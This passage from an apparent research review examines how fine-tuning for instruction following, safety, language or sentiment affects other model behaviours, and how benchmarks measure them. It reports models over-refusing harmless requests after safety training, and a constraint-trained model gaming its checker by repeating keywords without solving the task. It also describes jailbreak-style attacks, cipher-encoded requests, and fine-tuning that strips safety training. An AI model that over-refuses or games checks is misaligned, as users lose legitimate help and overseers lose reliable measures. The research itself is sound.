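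IFEval and IFBench mainly test capability, because each prompt spells out what the model should do. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, uses IFEval-style scoring but gives zero to any response that is in the wrong language, incoherent or very repetitive. A fine-tuned model's score on that version could fall because it answers in a different language, even if it follows instructions as well as before.

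AlpacaEval 2 measures how the model answers when the prompt leaves the style open, which is closer to a tendency. For each of 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compares the model's answer with a fixed answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that length strongly affects it. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons against its own usual answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

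They correct for this by fitting a model of the judge's choices,

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(\theta + \phi\tanh(d/s) + \psi\gamma_x\big),$$

where $\theta$ reflects the quality of the model relative to the baseline, $d$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the typical size of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. The coefficients $\phi$ and $\psi$ set how much length and difficulty matter. Setting $d$ to zero gives the win rate expected if both answers had the same length. The correction narrowed the range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%, so it removes most of the effect but not all. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that the corrected score of a Llama 3 model still ranged from 23% to 29% depending on how long the authors asked its answers to be.

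JSON training will probably make answers shorter, which could lower the raw win rate even if the model has lost nothing useful. Weak models also score close to zero against GPT-4 Turbo (an early 7-billion-parameter model, Alpaca, won 2.6%), which leaves little room to see a decline. The developer can avoid this by using her model from before the JSON training as the baseline, so that 50% means no change. Yin and colleagues similarly compared Gemma-2-2B models from different training methods directly with each other.

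Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model on constraints that a program can check. Its score rose on IFEval, which is scored by a program, and fell on AlpacaEval 2, which is scored by a judge model, so neither benchmark can replace the other.

### Languages

Most multilingual benchmarks test whether a model can correctly answer questions in another language. *MKQA* (Longpre, Lu and Daiber, 2020) contains 10,000 factual questions, each in 26 languages, with short reference answers. Not every question has an answer, and *MIA 2022 Shared Task* (2022), a competition that reused the data, used the 6,758 that do. Two papers that report "MKQA" may therefore have used quite different questions.

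A model that has started answering every French question in English can keep a perfect score on MGSM, the multilingual maths test described earlier, and on translated versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. MGSM checks a final number and MMLU checks a letter, and both look the same in French and English. On MKQA, the switch to English can lower the score, but only on some questions, and the drop looks like a loss of knowledge. A scorer that expects "Londres" may reject "London", for example, but a date is correct in both languages.

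All three test capability. Researchers often use the Language Confusion Benchmark, which covers 15 languages and appeared in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024), to find out which language a model uses. Some of its prompts are written in the target language, which tests a tendency. Others are in English and request an answer in another language, which tests a capability, so a developer should keep the two scores separate.

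The benchmark ignores whether the answer is correct. A classifier called fastText identifies the language of each line. If $R$ is the set of responses, $E_L$ those with at least one line in the wrong language, and $E_W$ those with a stray word in another language, the line-level and word-level pass rates are

$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E_L|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{WPR} = \frac{|(R \setminus E_L) \setminus E_W|}{|R \setminus E_L|}.$$

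Suppose a model writes 100 answers in Arabic. Twenty contain a line of English, and 8 of the remaining 80 contain a stray English word. LPR is then 80% and WPR is 90%. The benchmark also combines the two with a harmonic mean, which here is about 85%. WPR leaves out every response with a line-level error, so it can rise after training that makes the model worse. If the 8 answers with stray words were entirely in English instead, LPR would fall to 72% and WPR would rise to 100%.

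For languages in the Latin alphabet, the word-level check looks only for characters from other alphabets. "La réunion est cancelled" therefore passes as French unless fastText labels the whole line as English. JSON makes checking the language harder, because a French answer may appear between English field names.

Papers also use the same name for different measures. *TLPO* defines its word pass rate as the share of all words in the right character set. If 100 Arabic answers each had 200 words, exactly one of which was English, that rate would be 99.5%, while WPR on the benchmark would be zero.

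Some chat models now show little language confusion. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports frequent switches to English in Llama 3 8B but near-perfect line-level scores for Llama 3.1 8B. A high starting score helps detect losses because it has plenty of room to fall. It can still miss early damage, because the probability a model assigns to French text may drop a lot before the model writes a line of English.

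### Safety

Safety benchmarks mostly measure a model's tendency to comply with harmful requests. The usual metric is the attack success rate, the share of these requests that the model complies with. A retention test normally uses the requests as written, without the elaborate disguises that researchers use to attack a model.

AdvBench has 520 requests, many of them near-copies of each other. Souly, Lu and colleagues counted 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions (*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, 2024). If a model changed how it handled that one request, its score would move by almost 5 percentage points, and the single change would look like 24 separate pieces of evidence.

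JailbreakBench has 100 distinct harmful requests in ten categories. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) took 18 of them from AdvBench, so results on the two sets are not fully independent. They also wrote a harmless request on the same topic as each harmful one. For instance, they paired a request for a business plan for a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations.

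SORRY-Bench covers its topics more evenly, with 10 requests on each of 44 topics. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) used it to measure compliance rates of 18% for Gemma 7B, 22% for Llama 3 8B and 67% for Mistral 7B. A higher compliance rate is not always worse, because the topics include legal advice, which many developers want their models to give. With 10 requests per topic, one changed answer moves a topic's score by 10 percentage points.

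These scores mean little without a test of harmless requests. XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. The safe questions are short, in English and deliberately tricky, so the refusal rate on them will overstate how often a model refuses ordinary users.

The table shows why harmful and harmless requests both matter. It gives invented results, on 100 of each, for a model before training and for two ways training could ruin it. String matching, a common method that takes little compute, counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

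| Model | Harmful requests: attack success, careful judge | Harmful requests: attack success, string matching | Harmless requests: refused, string matching | Harmless requests: usefully answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 14% | 4% | 95% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Outputs nonsense | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Both ruined models score as safer than the original on the careful judge's attack success rate. Counting refusals of harmless requests exposes the model that refuses everything, but not the nonsense model, which never refuses. A developer who used a judge for the harmful requests and string matching for the harmless ones would give the nonsense model a perfect score on both. She needs to check that the model answers harmless requests usefully.

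Real models show milder versions of both problems. Röttger and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B with and without its original system prompt, a set of standing instructions that urged caution. The model fully complied with none of the 200 unsafe questions in either case, so attack success rate alone would have shown no difference. But with the prompt, it fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%, compared with 14% and 15.6% without it.

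Xie and colleagues rewrote their requests in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, and Mistral 7B's compliance dropped from 67% to about zero. Most models in that test couldn't read the cipher and often replied with gibberish, which the scoring counts as refusal. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) suspect a similar cause for an apparent safety gain in Qwen3-0.6B, which also complied less often with ordinary requests after tuning.

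Souly and colleagues deal with nonsense by scoring how useful a response would be to someone with harmful aims:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. Refusals and gibberish both score zero. This is a sensible measure of danger, but a drop in the score could mean that the model has become more cautious or less able, so studies of retention should report the refusal term separately.

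The choice of judge can change the result as much as the training does. Chao and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 responses. String matching agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time and wrongly flagged 64.2% of the acceptable responses as harmful. Llama 3 70B, with a suitable prompt, agreed 90.7% of the time. Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on human labels. It matched people's judgements slightly better than GPT-4o did, and took about 11 seconds per run of the benchmark instead of 260.

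String matching would be especially risky in the JSON case. The version that Röttger and colleagues tried looks for apologetic phrases at the start of a response. A JSON-trained model might refuse with a JSON object containing an "error" field, and the script would record that as compliance. The developer would then measure a sharp drop in refusals even though only their format had changed.

Safety results in English may not hold in other languages. When Xie and colleagues translated their requests into French, compliance rose by 2 to 8 points in seven of eight models. Hawkins and colleagues tested tuned models in nine languages and found that the effect of tuning on safety depended on the language of the test.

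### Sentiment

Labelled datasets test whether a model recognises sentiment. IMDb contains 50,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative, with 25,000 set aside for testing. Twitter Financial News Sentiment has about 12,000 finance-related tweets, labelled bearish, bullish or neutral. The model chooses a label for each text, and the score is usually accuracy. Training a model for a positive tone could damage its ability to recognise sentiment. A model that called every IMDb review positive would still score 50%, so the developer should check accuracy on negative reviews separately.

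Expressing sentiment is different from recognizing it. A model can label an angry review correctly and still reply to everything cheerfully. To measure expression, researchers collect the model's own responses and have a classifier or a judge score how positive they are. In the original DPO experiments, Rafailov and colleagues had the model continue the opening words of IMDb reviews and used a classifier to score the continuations. Yin and colleagues used the Twitter data but reported the share of outputs that were positive. Readers therefore can't tell from a dataset's name alone whether a paper measured recognition or expression.

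Financial sentiment labels are also a poor measure of tone. "Bullish" means the writer expects prices to rise, which a dry sentence can express. A classifier may also confuse the tone of a reply with its subject, and score a kind, accurate summary of bad news as negative. In that case, the easiest way for a model to raise its score is to leave out the bad news.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerEval, which scores tone and quality separately. It covers 24 sentiment goals, from general enthusiasm to using the word "hooray", with 30 test questions each. GPT-4.1-mini gives each response three ratings from 0 to 4, for how well it conveys the goal, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. SteerEval combines the ratings with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of them is low. A response rated 4 for enthusiasm, 4 for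 following the instruction and 1 for fluency gets 2, whereas the ordinary average would be 3.

Unsteered models scored between 0.86 and 1.40 for the most general sentiment goals and almost exactly zero for the most specific ones. The general goals are therefore more useful for detecting a loss of expression, because a score that starts near zero, such as one for saying "hooray", has almost no room to fall. Here too, the separate ratings are more informative than their mean, since a drop in the mean could come from duller answers or from broken grammar.

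### General ability

MMLU, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) all measure capability. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, from law to physics, each with four options. GSM8K has 1,319 school maths test problems, scored on the final number. BBH has about 6,500 questions in 23 kinds of reasoning task, such as following a series of swaps to work out who ends up holding which object.

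Pyatkin and colleagues report that Tülu 3, which again is larger than the small models of interest here, scores 68.2 on MMLU, 87.6 on GSM8K and 69.0 on BBH. The scores of its intermediate versions show that benchmarks of general ability can move in different directions during training. Between the end of SFT and the end of DPO, GSM8K rose from 76.2 to 84.3 and MMLU from 65.9 to 68.7, while BBH fell from 69.7 to 68.7.

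MMLU is an easy test of retention because the model only has to pick a letter. It might do this nearly as well as before even if its longer answers have become repetitive or confused. Guessing gives 25%, so a small model that starts at 35% can fall only 10 points before it reaches chance. GSM8K requires several correct steps in a row, so it tends to reveal problems that MMLU would not, though only in arithmetic.

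Running a full benchmark on dozens of trained models takes a lot of compute, which makes short versions appealing. TinyMMLU uses 100 questions chosen so that results on them predict the full score. Hawkins and colleagues ran it on more than 350 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For a model that scores around 60%, accuracy on 100 random questions has a standard error of 4.9 points, compared with 0.4 on the full test. Careful selection of the questions reduces the error, but it relies on patterns in how earlier models answered, and damage from fine-tuning may not follow those patterns. TinyMMLU also has fewer than two questions per subject, so it can't show that a model has lost knowledge of a particular subject, such as law.

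General scores say little about safety. In the same experiments, compliance with harmful requests often changed while TinyMMLU scores barely moved.

### How answer extraction and chat templates create false losses

A scoring script can miss an answer in an unfamiliar format, as in the earlier multiple-choice example, or pick out the wrong part of a response. Many GSM8K scripts take the last number. If a model trained to write JSON returns an object with the correct answer, 18, followed by a field for the number of steps, 3, the script takes 3 and marks the response wrong. A limit on response length can also lower scores, because a model that has become wordier may reach the limit before it gives the answer.

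Some MMLU scripts take whichever of A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as the next token, which avoids extracting an answer from generated text. This works whatever format the model prefers, but after JSON training, nearly all the probability may go to an opening brace. The script then ranks four letters that the model was very unlikely to write.

A simple safeguard is to report how many responses the script could not read. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right before training, with 10 unreadable responses, and 600 right afterwards, with 120 unreadable. Accuracy has fallen by 10 points overall, but by only 2.5 points among the readable responses, from 70.7% to 68.2%. The smaller figure could also mislead if the unreadable answers were mostly to hard questions, so someone should read a sample of them. The larger figure still matters to a user whose software expects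 the old format.

Chat templates cause subtler errors. A template is the set of special markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Chat models learn to behave as assistants when these markers are present, and may act more like pretrained models without them. Xie and colleagues found that leaving the markers out raised compliance with harmful requests by 7 to 30 points in Llama 2 and Gemma models, but did not affect Llama 3 models. A developer who tested her original model with the template and her tuned one without it could mistake the resulting rise in compliance for a loss of safety training.

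Using the same chat template before and after fine-tuning is usually the right fix, but it isn't enough if the fine-tuning used a different one. The model may then show the new behaviour only with the new template and the old behaviour mainly with the old one. Testing both models with both templates takes four runs and shows whether the result depends on the template. Pretrained models are harder to compare because they have no chat template, which is why Pyatkin and colleagues left the "before" scores for these models blank.

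### The benchmarks side by side

| Domain | Benchmark | Measure | Main weakness for judging retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | IFEval | Capability: share of instructions or prompts that pass a program's check | Models practise on its 25 types, and the content can be wrong |
| Instruction following | IFBench | Capability: the same checks on 58 new constraints | Low starting scores leave little to lose |
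| Open-ended chat | AlpacaEval 2 | Mostly tendency: how often a judge prefers the answer | The length of answers affects the score, even after correction |
| Languages | MKQA | Capability: match with a short reference answer | Mixes knowledge with choice of language; some questions have no answer |
| Languages | MGSM, translated MMLU | Capability: correct number or letter | A model can pass while writing in English |
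| Languages | Language Confusion Benchmark | Tendency or capability, depending on the prompt: responses in the right language | Ignores correctness and misses stray English words in French |
| Safety | AdvBench | Tendency: attack success rate | Many near-duplicates; rewards refusing everything |
| Safety | JailbreakBench | Tendency: attack success rate, with matched harmless requests | Only 100 requests of each kind |
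| Safety | SORRY-Bench | Tendency: compliance across 44 topics | Counts nonsense as refusal |
| Wrongly refused requests | XSTest | Tendency: refusals of safe questions | Short, deliberately tricky questions in English |
| Sentiment | IMDb, Twitter Financial News Sentiment | Capability: correct labels | Recognising a tone is different from using it |
| Sentiment | SteerEval | Steered expression: judge's ratings of tone, instruction following and fluency | The combined score hides which rating changed |
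| General ability | MMLU | Capability: correct letter | Picking a letter can survive damage to longer answers |
| General ability | GSM8K, BBH | Capability: correct final answer | Sensitive to answer format and length limits |
| General ability | TinyMMLU | Capability: estimate of the MMLU score | Too few questions to detect small or single-subject losses |

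## Experiments that train instruction following or safety

Each of these experiments fills in part of one row of a cross-effect matrix. Researchers train a model to follow instructions or to refuse harmful requests, check that the target behaviour changed, and test a few other things. Many of the models have more than 4 billion parameters, and several studies use SFT or reinforcement learning where a developer might use DPO.

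### Training on constraints that a program can check

Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, also trained models to follow this kind of constraint. Their main experiment started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after SFT and DPO. They added constraints, such as a word limit or a list of required keywords, to ordinary requests and trained the model on them with RLVR. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a program checked which constraints each answer met, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. Most of their runs used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts.

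The training constraints came from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new types. None came from IFBench, so IFBench tests the model on constraints that were not used in training.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after DPO (starting point) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 68.7 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| After RLVR on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 66.4 | 83.2 | 68.9 |
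| After Tülu 3's own RLVR stage | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 68.2 | 87.6 | 69.0 |

The training worked and carried over to new constraints. The rise on IFBench amounts to about 57 more prompts out of 300, but it was uneven. Success on constraints about particular words rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, while success on counting constraints rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%.

Scores on GSM8K (arithmetic) and BBH barely changed. The GSM8K drop is about 15 problems out of 1,319, which could easily be noise. MMLU fell by 2.3 points, too much to be explained by the choice of questions in a test that size, although another training seed might have given a different figure. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell much more, by over a third. A developer who had checked only MMLU, GSM8K and BBH would have concluded that the training had done almost no harm.

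The last row of the table suggests that RLVR itself does not cause the loss. Tülu 3's own RLVR stage started from the same point and did not lower the AlpacaEval 2 score, but it raised the IFEval score by only 1.3 points.

Pyatkin and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 each request without its constraint and had it rate how well the model's response answered the request. After training, the model met more constraints but received lower ratings. Their most extreme example is a maths problem about finding the price that maximises a flower shop's profit. The prompt also asks for at least 972 words, five uses of "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted passages. The model's response repeats the keywords in bold and never attempts the maths, which a program that checks only the constraints would not penalise.

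Some conflict is unavoidable, because a summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet will be poor. But AlpacaEval 2 mostly leaves the style open, so the drop in scores there means the damage had spread to requests with no such conflict.

Their remedy adds a second score. A reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) gives each response a score $S$, and the total reward becomes

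$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

where $V$ is the reward for meeting the constraints. The threshold of 7 is roughly the average score that this reward model gives. The wall of keywords would still earn $V$, but it would lose half a point where a sensible answer gains a whole one.

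After 1,100 training steps, this version scored 86.1 on IFEval, 30 on IFBench and 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2. It avoided most of the loss, but it also missed more than half of the IFEval gain and about three quarters of the IFBench gain. Retention may therefore have improved partly because training changed the model less. Testing this would require the AlpacaEval 2 score of the constraints-only run from the point where it reached 86.1 on IFEval.

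Pyatkin and colleagues also applied their training directly to a pretrained Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, skipping SFT and DPO. It scored 53.7 on IFBench but won only 1.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons and solved 15.3% of GSM8K problems. The two low scores can't be counted as forgetting, because the model had never learned to be an assistant and there are no scores from before the training to compare them with.

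### DPO and RLVR on the same prompts

The same checking programs can sort responses into preference pairs. Pyatkin and colleagues collected responses from five other models and paired a response that met every constraint with one that broke at least one constraint. This gave them a set of 31,751 prompts. They trained on this set with DPO and, separately, with RLVR.

| Starting point | IFEval, DPO | IFEval, RLVR | IFBench, DPO | IFBench, RLVR |
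|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 76.89 | 85.77 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT and DPO | 79.67 | 89.65 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

RLVR scored 9 to 10 points higher on IFEval, whose constraint types appeared in the training data. On new constraints it led by only 1 to 3 points, or four to ten prompts out of 300, which could be noise. The case for RLVR is therefore much stronger when a developer can list the constraints in advance.

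The DPO runs may also have trained the model only weakly. They used a β of 5, which is 50 times the smaller value in the earlier worked example. At that value, the push from a pair drops to about 15% of its starting strength once the gap in log-probability between the two responses has grown by 0.5. The pairs were also skewed towards easy prompts. Of the responses that met every constraint, 54% had only one to meet, and 2% had five.

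This comparison measured only instruction following, so the developer can't learn from it which method would have made her model lose more of its French or more of its refusals. She can't learn this from the AlpacaEval result above either, because that came from a different RLVR run with no DPO counterpart.

### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, looked for an alignment tax in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They used SFT to teach three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, all built by other groups from the same Qwen chat model, to refuse harmful requests. They tried two datasets of about 1,000 examples each. In DirectRefusal, every refusal follows the same short piece of reasoning. The other dataset, a sample from SafeChain, contains long reasoning.

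The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and the share of 1,000 harmful requests that drew a harmful answer.

| Model | GPQA: before | GPQA: DirectRefusal | GPQA: SafeChain | Harmful: before | Harmful: DirectRefusal | Harmful: SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59 | 35.35 | 51.52 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 55.56 | 40.40 | 54.55 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
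| LIMO-32B | 49.49 | 34.85 | 41.41 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

Training on direct refusals lowered GPQA accuracy by about 15 points in two of the models and by 23 points in the third, s1.1-32B. That model was also tested on maths. Its MATH500 score fell from 91.6 to 48.8, and it solved 4 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, down from 12. Its average across the three tests fell by 31 points. The original Qwen chat model scores 40.40 on GPQA, so the safety training erased all that these models had gained on that test from learning to reason, and left two of them below the original model.

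Training on SafeChain reduced capabilities less, though with a smaller improvement in safety. LIMO-32B scored 8 points lower on GPQA after this training and gave slightly more harmful answers. Because the two datasets improved safety by such different amounts, the table doesn't show which would reduce capabilities less for the same safety gain.

It is also unclear how much ability the models lost. DirectRefusal contains only short, formulaic reasoning, and a model that has learned to reason briefly will do badly on hard physics questions even if it could still solve them with longer reasoning. Part of the tax may therefore be a changed tendency rather than a lost ability.

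### Attempts to reduce the tax

If the wording of the safety data is the problem, a developer could keep the refusals and change the wording. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind SORRY-Bench, tried this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had the model they were about to train rewrite each safety example in its own words. If the rewrite exceeded 5,000 tokens or commented on the task, they used the original text instead. Then they ran ordinary SFT.

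On a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, fine-tuning on the original DirectRefusal data cut average accuracy on four reasoning and knowledge tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. With the reworded data, accuracy was 48.7%, but safety was 96.3% rather than 99.5%, so weaker training might explain some of the difference in accuracy. A second dataset, R1-ACT, gives a cleaner comparison because both versions reached the same safety score, 98.4%. Accuracy was 21.1% with the original wording and 42.3% with the model's own. On a third dataset, STAR-1, rewording raised accuracy by only 3.4 points. At 32 billion parameters, rewording recovered 13 of the 21 points lost with the original DirectRefusal data.

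The best result came from using LoRA on a compressed copy of the model. With reworded data, safety rose from 38.3% to 98.7% and accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.2%, which is about as close to selective retention as anything in this section. Oddly, in the comparison run with the original wording, the safety average stayed at 38.3%, as if no training had taken place. It is hard to see why rewording alone should make such a large difference, and someone should repeat the experiment before relying on the result.

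Reinforcement learning is another option, because the model learns from its own outputs and can practise other skills at the same time. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) mixed harmful requests with maths, coding and general questions. A judge model rewarded responses to the harmful requests for open reasoning about safety, harmless content, an answer consistent with the reasoning, and useful alternatives. The method also removes any part of a safety update that would work against the reasoning update.

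| Model size | Safety: before | Safety: after | General ability: before | General ability: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 30.98 | 82.66 | 45.94 | 47.39 |
| 7 billion | 44.03 | 92.80 | 65.50 | 64.82 |
| 14 billion | 65.80 | 94.28 | 73.35 | 73.84 |

General ability here is the average of two maths tests, two coding tests and MMLU. The smallest model, at 1.5 billion parameters, is within the size range of interest and loses no more than 2 points on any test. But other methods also caused fairly small losses in this setting. The same model lost 1.7 points with plain reinforcement learning on a single safety reward, and 2.5 with SFT on STAR-1. Xie and colleagues measured a 17-point loss with STAR-1 on a different model. The size of the loss evidently depends a great deal on the starting model and the training settings, so a figure from one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

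The training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. It refused 4.67% of them before training and 47.67% afterwards. Adding harmless requests to the training data lowered the refusal rate to 22.33%, still nearly five times the original, and reduced safety by about 3 points. The safety scores in the table above match those of the version trained without the harmless requests. That version kept its maths ability, but many users would still have found it much worse because it refused almost half of the harmless prompts.

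Xie and colleagues found the same thing with the original SFT datasets. Their starting model refused none of XSTest's safe questions, but after training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1, it refused about half. With only ten STAR-1 examples, it reached 98.2% on safety and refused about 70% of the safe questions. After training on all 959 R1-ACT examples, the model refused 19%, because that dataset includes harmless requests with responses that identify them as harmless. When they trained it on ten R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful requests, it refused 56%.

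It seems to be very easy to teach a model to refuse, but hard to teach it when not to. The JSON developer runs a similar risk if every prompt in her training pairs calls for JSON, because the model then sees no examples of when prose would be better.

### Safety training on models of 1 to 2 billion parameters

Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Not Universal*, used DPO to fine-tune a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. They used prompts meant to trick a model into writing hate speech about a particular group. In each preference pair, the preferred response was a refusal by Google's Gemini, and the dispreferred response was hate speech the Llama model had written.

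To test whether the training generalised, they removed every prompt about Native Americans from the training data and then tested on about 2,000 of those prompts. The defence rate, the share of attacks that failed, rose from 0.32 to 0.73. When they did the same with attacks that present hate speech as an exercise in logic, the rate rose from 0.06 to 0.39. The training therefore generalised better to a new group of people than to a new style of attack.

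They measured no effects outside the trained behaviour. They acknowledge in their limitations section that they had no harmless prompts to test for excessive refusal, and they leave open the effect on broader abilities. This is a serious gap because every preferred response was a refusal and models readily over-learn refusing.

Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, come closer to the developer's situation. They trained four models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters each (two Gemmas, a Llama and a Qwen), and they did test other abilities. Their method, Self-MOA, runs in a loop. One model writes attack prompts, the model in training answers each several times, and two automatic judges score the answers for safety and helpfulness. The scores produce preference pairs, and after about 1,000 pairs the model trains on them with a version of DPO that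 handles two goals at once. They weighted safety at 0.99 and helpfulness at 0.01, and ran five to eight rounds depending on the model.

Safety on attack prompts improved by 41.2% on average, but helpfulness on harmless prompts fell by 4.1%. Average performance on MMLU and three tests of commonsense reasoning and reading rose by 2.56%.

These results are encouraging, but a major limitation is that Saha and colleagues first removed the models' existing safety training by fine-tuning them on 15,582 harmful questions and answers. The percentages compare the finished models with these stripped models. Removing the safety training changed the general scores by only about 1% or less on average, but the experiment restores a behaviour the models used to have, which may disturb other things less than teaching a new one. Saha and colleagues warn that results could differ for a model whose safety training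 is still in place, which is the kind most developers download. The tests were also in English and mostly asked the model to choose among options or complete a passage, so they would miss a change in language or in the quality of longer answers.

### Does safety training carry over to other languages?

In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) took multilingual models that simply continue a text and ran DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, all in English. They then gave the models openings in 17 languages, sampled 25 continuations of each, and measured how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

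On average across the languages, the rate fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and from 45.6% to 6.3% for a BLOOM model (1.7 billion). Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters improved less, ending between 14.5% and 23.2%, probably because Li and colleagues used LoRA for those. mGPT improved least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The better a model was at matching sentences in a language with their English translations, the more the training generally carried over to that language.

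Training on one language also made the model's text less toxic in 16 others. This is useful for reducing toxicity in all 17 languages, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to control which languages the training changes.

It also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, from 18.74 to 23.68 for mGPT and from 18.56 to 25.38 for the small BLOOM, which suggests less fluent writing. The larger Llama and Aya models became more repetitive. Higher learning rates reduced both toxicity and fluency further.

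Li and colleagues checked other abilities in only one model, the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM, in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese. Across three tests in each language, scores changed by between −0.07 and +0.68 points. However, the model's MMLU scores started close to chance, at 27% to 29%, so they had little room to fall. The researchers did not run these tests on the two small models, whose fluency fell most.

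Refusing harmful instructions is a different behaviour from avoiding toxic text, and Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which refusal transferred poorly between languages. One answer is to train in many languages at once. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) generated harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages by turning English prompts into templates, translating the templates and filling in the blanks. They ran SFT on refusals and helpful answers mixed with general instruction data, then DPO on pairs sampled from the resulting model. Each cell in the table gives the score before training, after SFT and after DPO.

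| Model | Attack success | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 61.6 → 60.1 → 61.7 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 70.2 → 63.1 → 64.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 67.1 → 60.6 → 62.3 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 72.0 → 65.2 → 63.6 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

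Attack success fell, and by nearly as much in languages that were not in the training data. Arithmetic scores also fell, by 7 to 16 points in total, and nearly all of that loss came from the SFT stage. DPO then moved GSM8K scores by about a point or less and usually reduced the number of harmless requests that the models refused. This agrees with Thede and colleagues' finding that DPO tends to do less damage than SFT.

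Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the general instruction data, more than the refusals, hurt arithmetic, and they may be right. Training a copy of each model on the general data alone would settle the question. Until then, the loss in arithmetic is not a reliable measure of the effect of safety training. The figures for harmless requests also call for caution, because human reviewers agreed that only 65% of the supposedly harmless prompts were harmless.

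MMLU and GSM8K are English tests, so these scores don't show what happened to ability in the other languages. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, do report some multilingual scores. They noticed that a model's safety in a language tracks how strongly it favours a safe response over an unsafe one. Call this gap $G$, the difference in average log-probability per token. For Llama 3.1 8B, $G$ was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili, where 9% and 57% of harmful requests succeeded. Their method trains the gap in each other language, $G_t$, towards the English one:

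$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\beta\,G_t - G_{\text{en}}\right)^2 + \left\lVert h_{\text{en}} - h_{\text{en}}^{\text{ref}} \right\rVert^2$$

The English gap, which serves as the teaching signal, comes from the frozen reference model. The second term keeps $h_{\text{en}}$, the model's internal activity at the end of an English prompt, close to its original value.

With 100 preference pairs in each of seven languages, DPO cut average attack success on a multilingual test from 31.9% to 14.7%, and MPO cut it to 6.0%. In Swahili, however, DPO barely changed the rate (37.8% before, 37.1% after), while MPO cut it to 10.8%. On a second test, both methods reduced attack success in Swahili.

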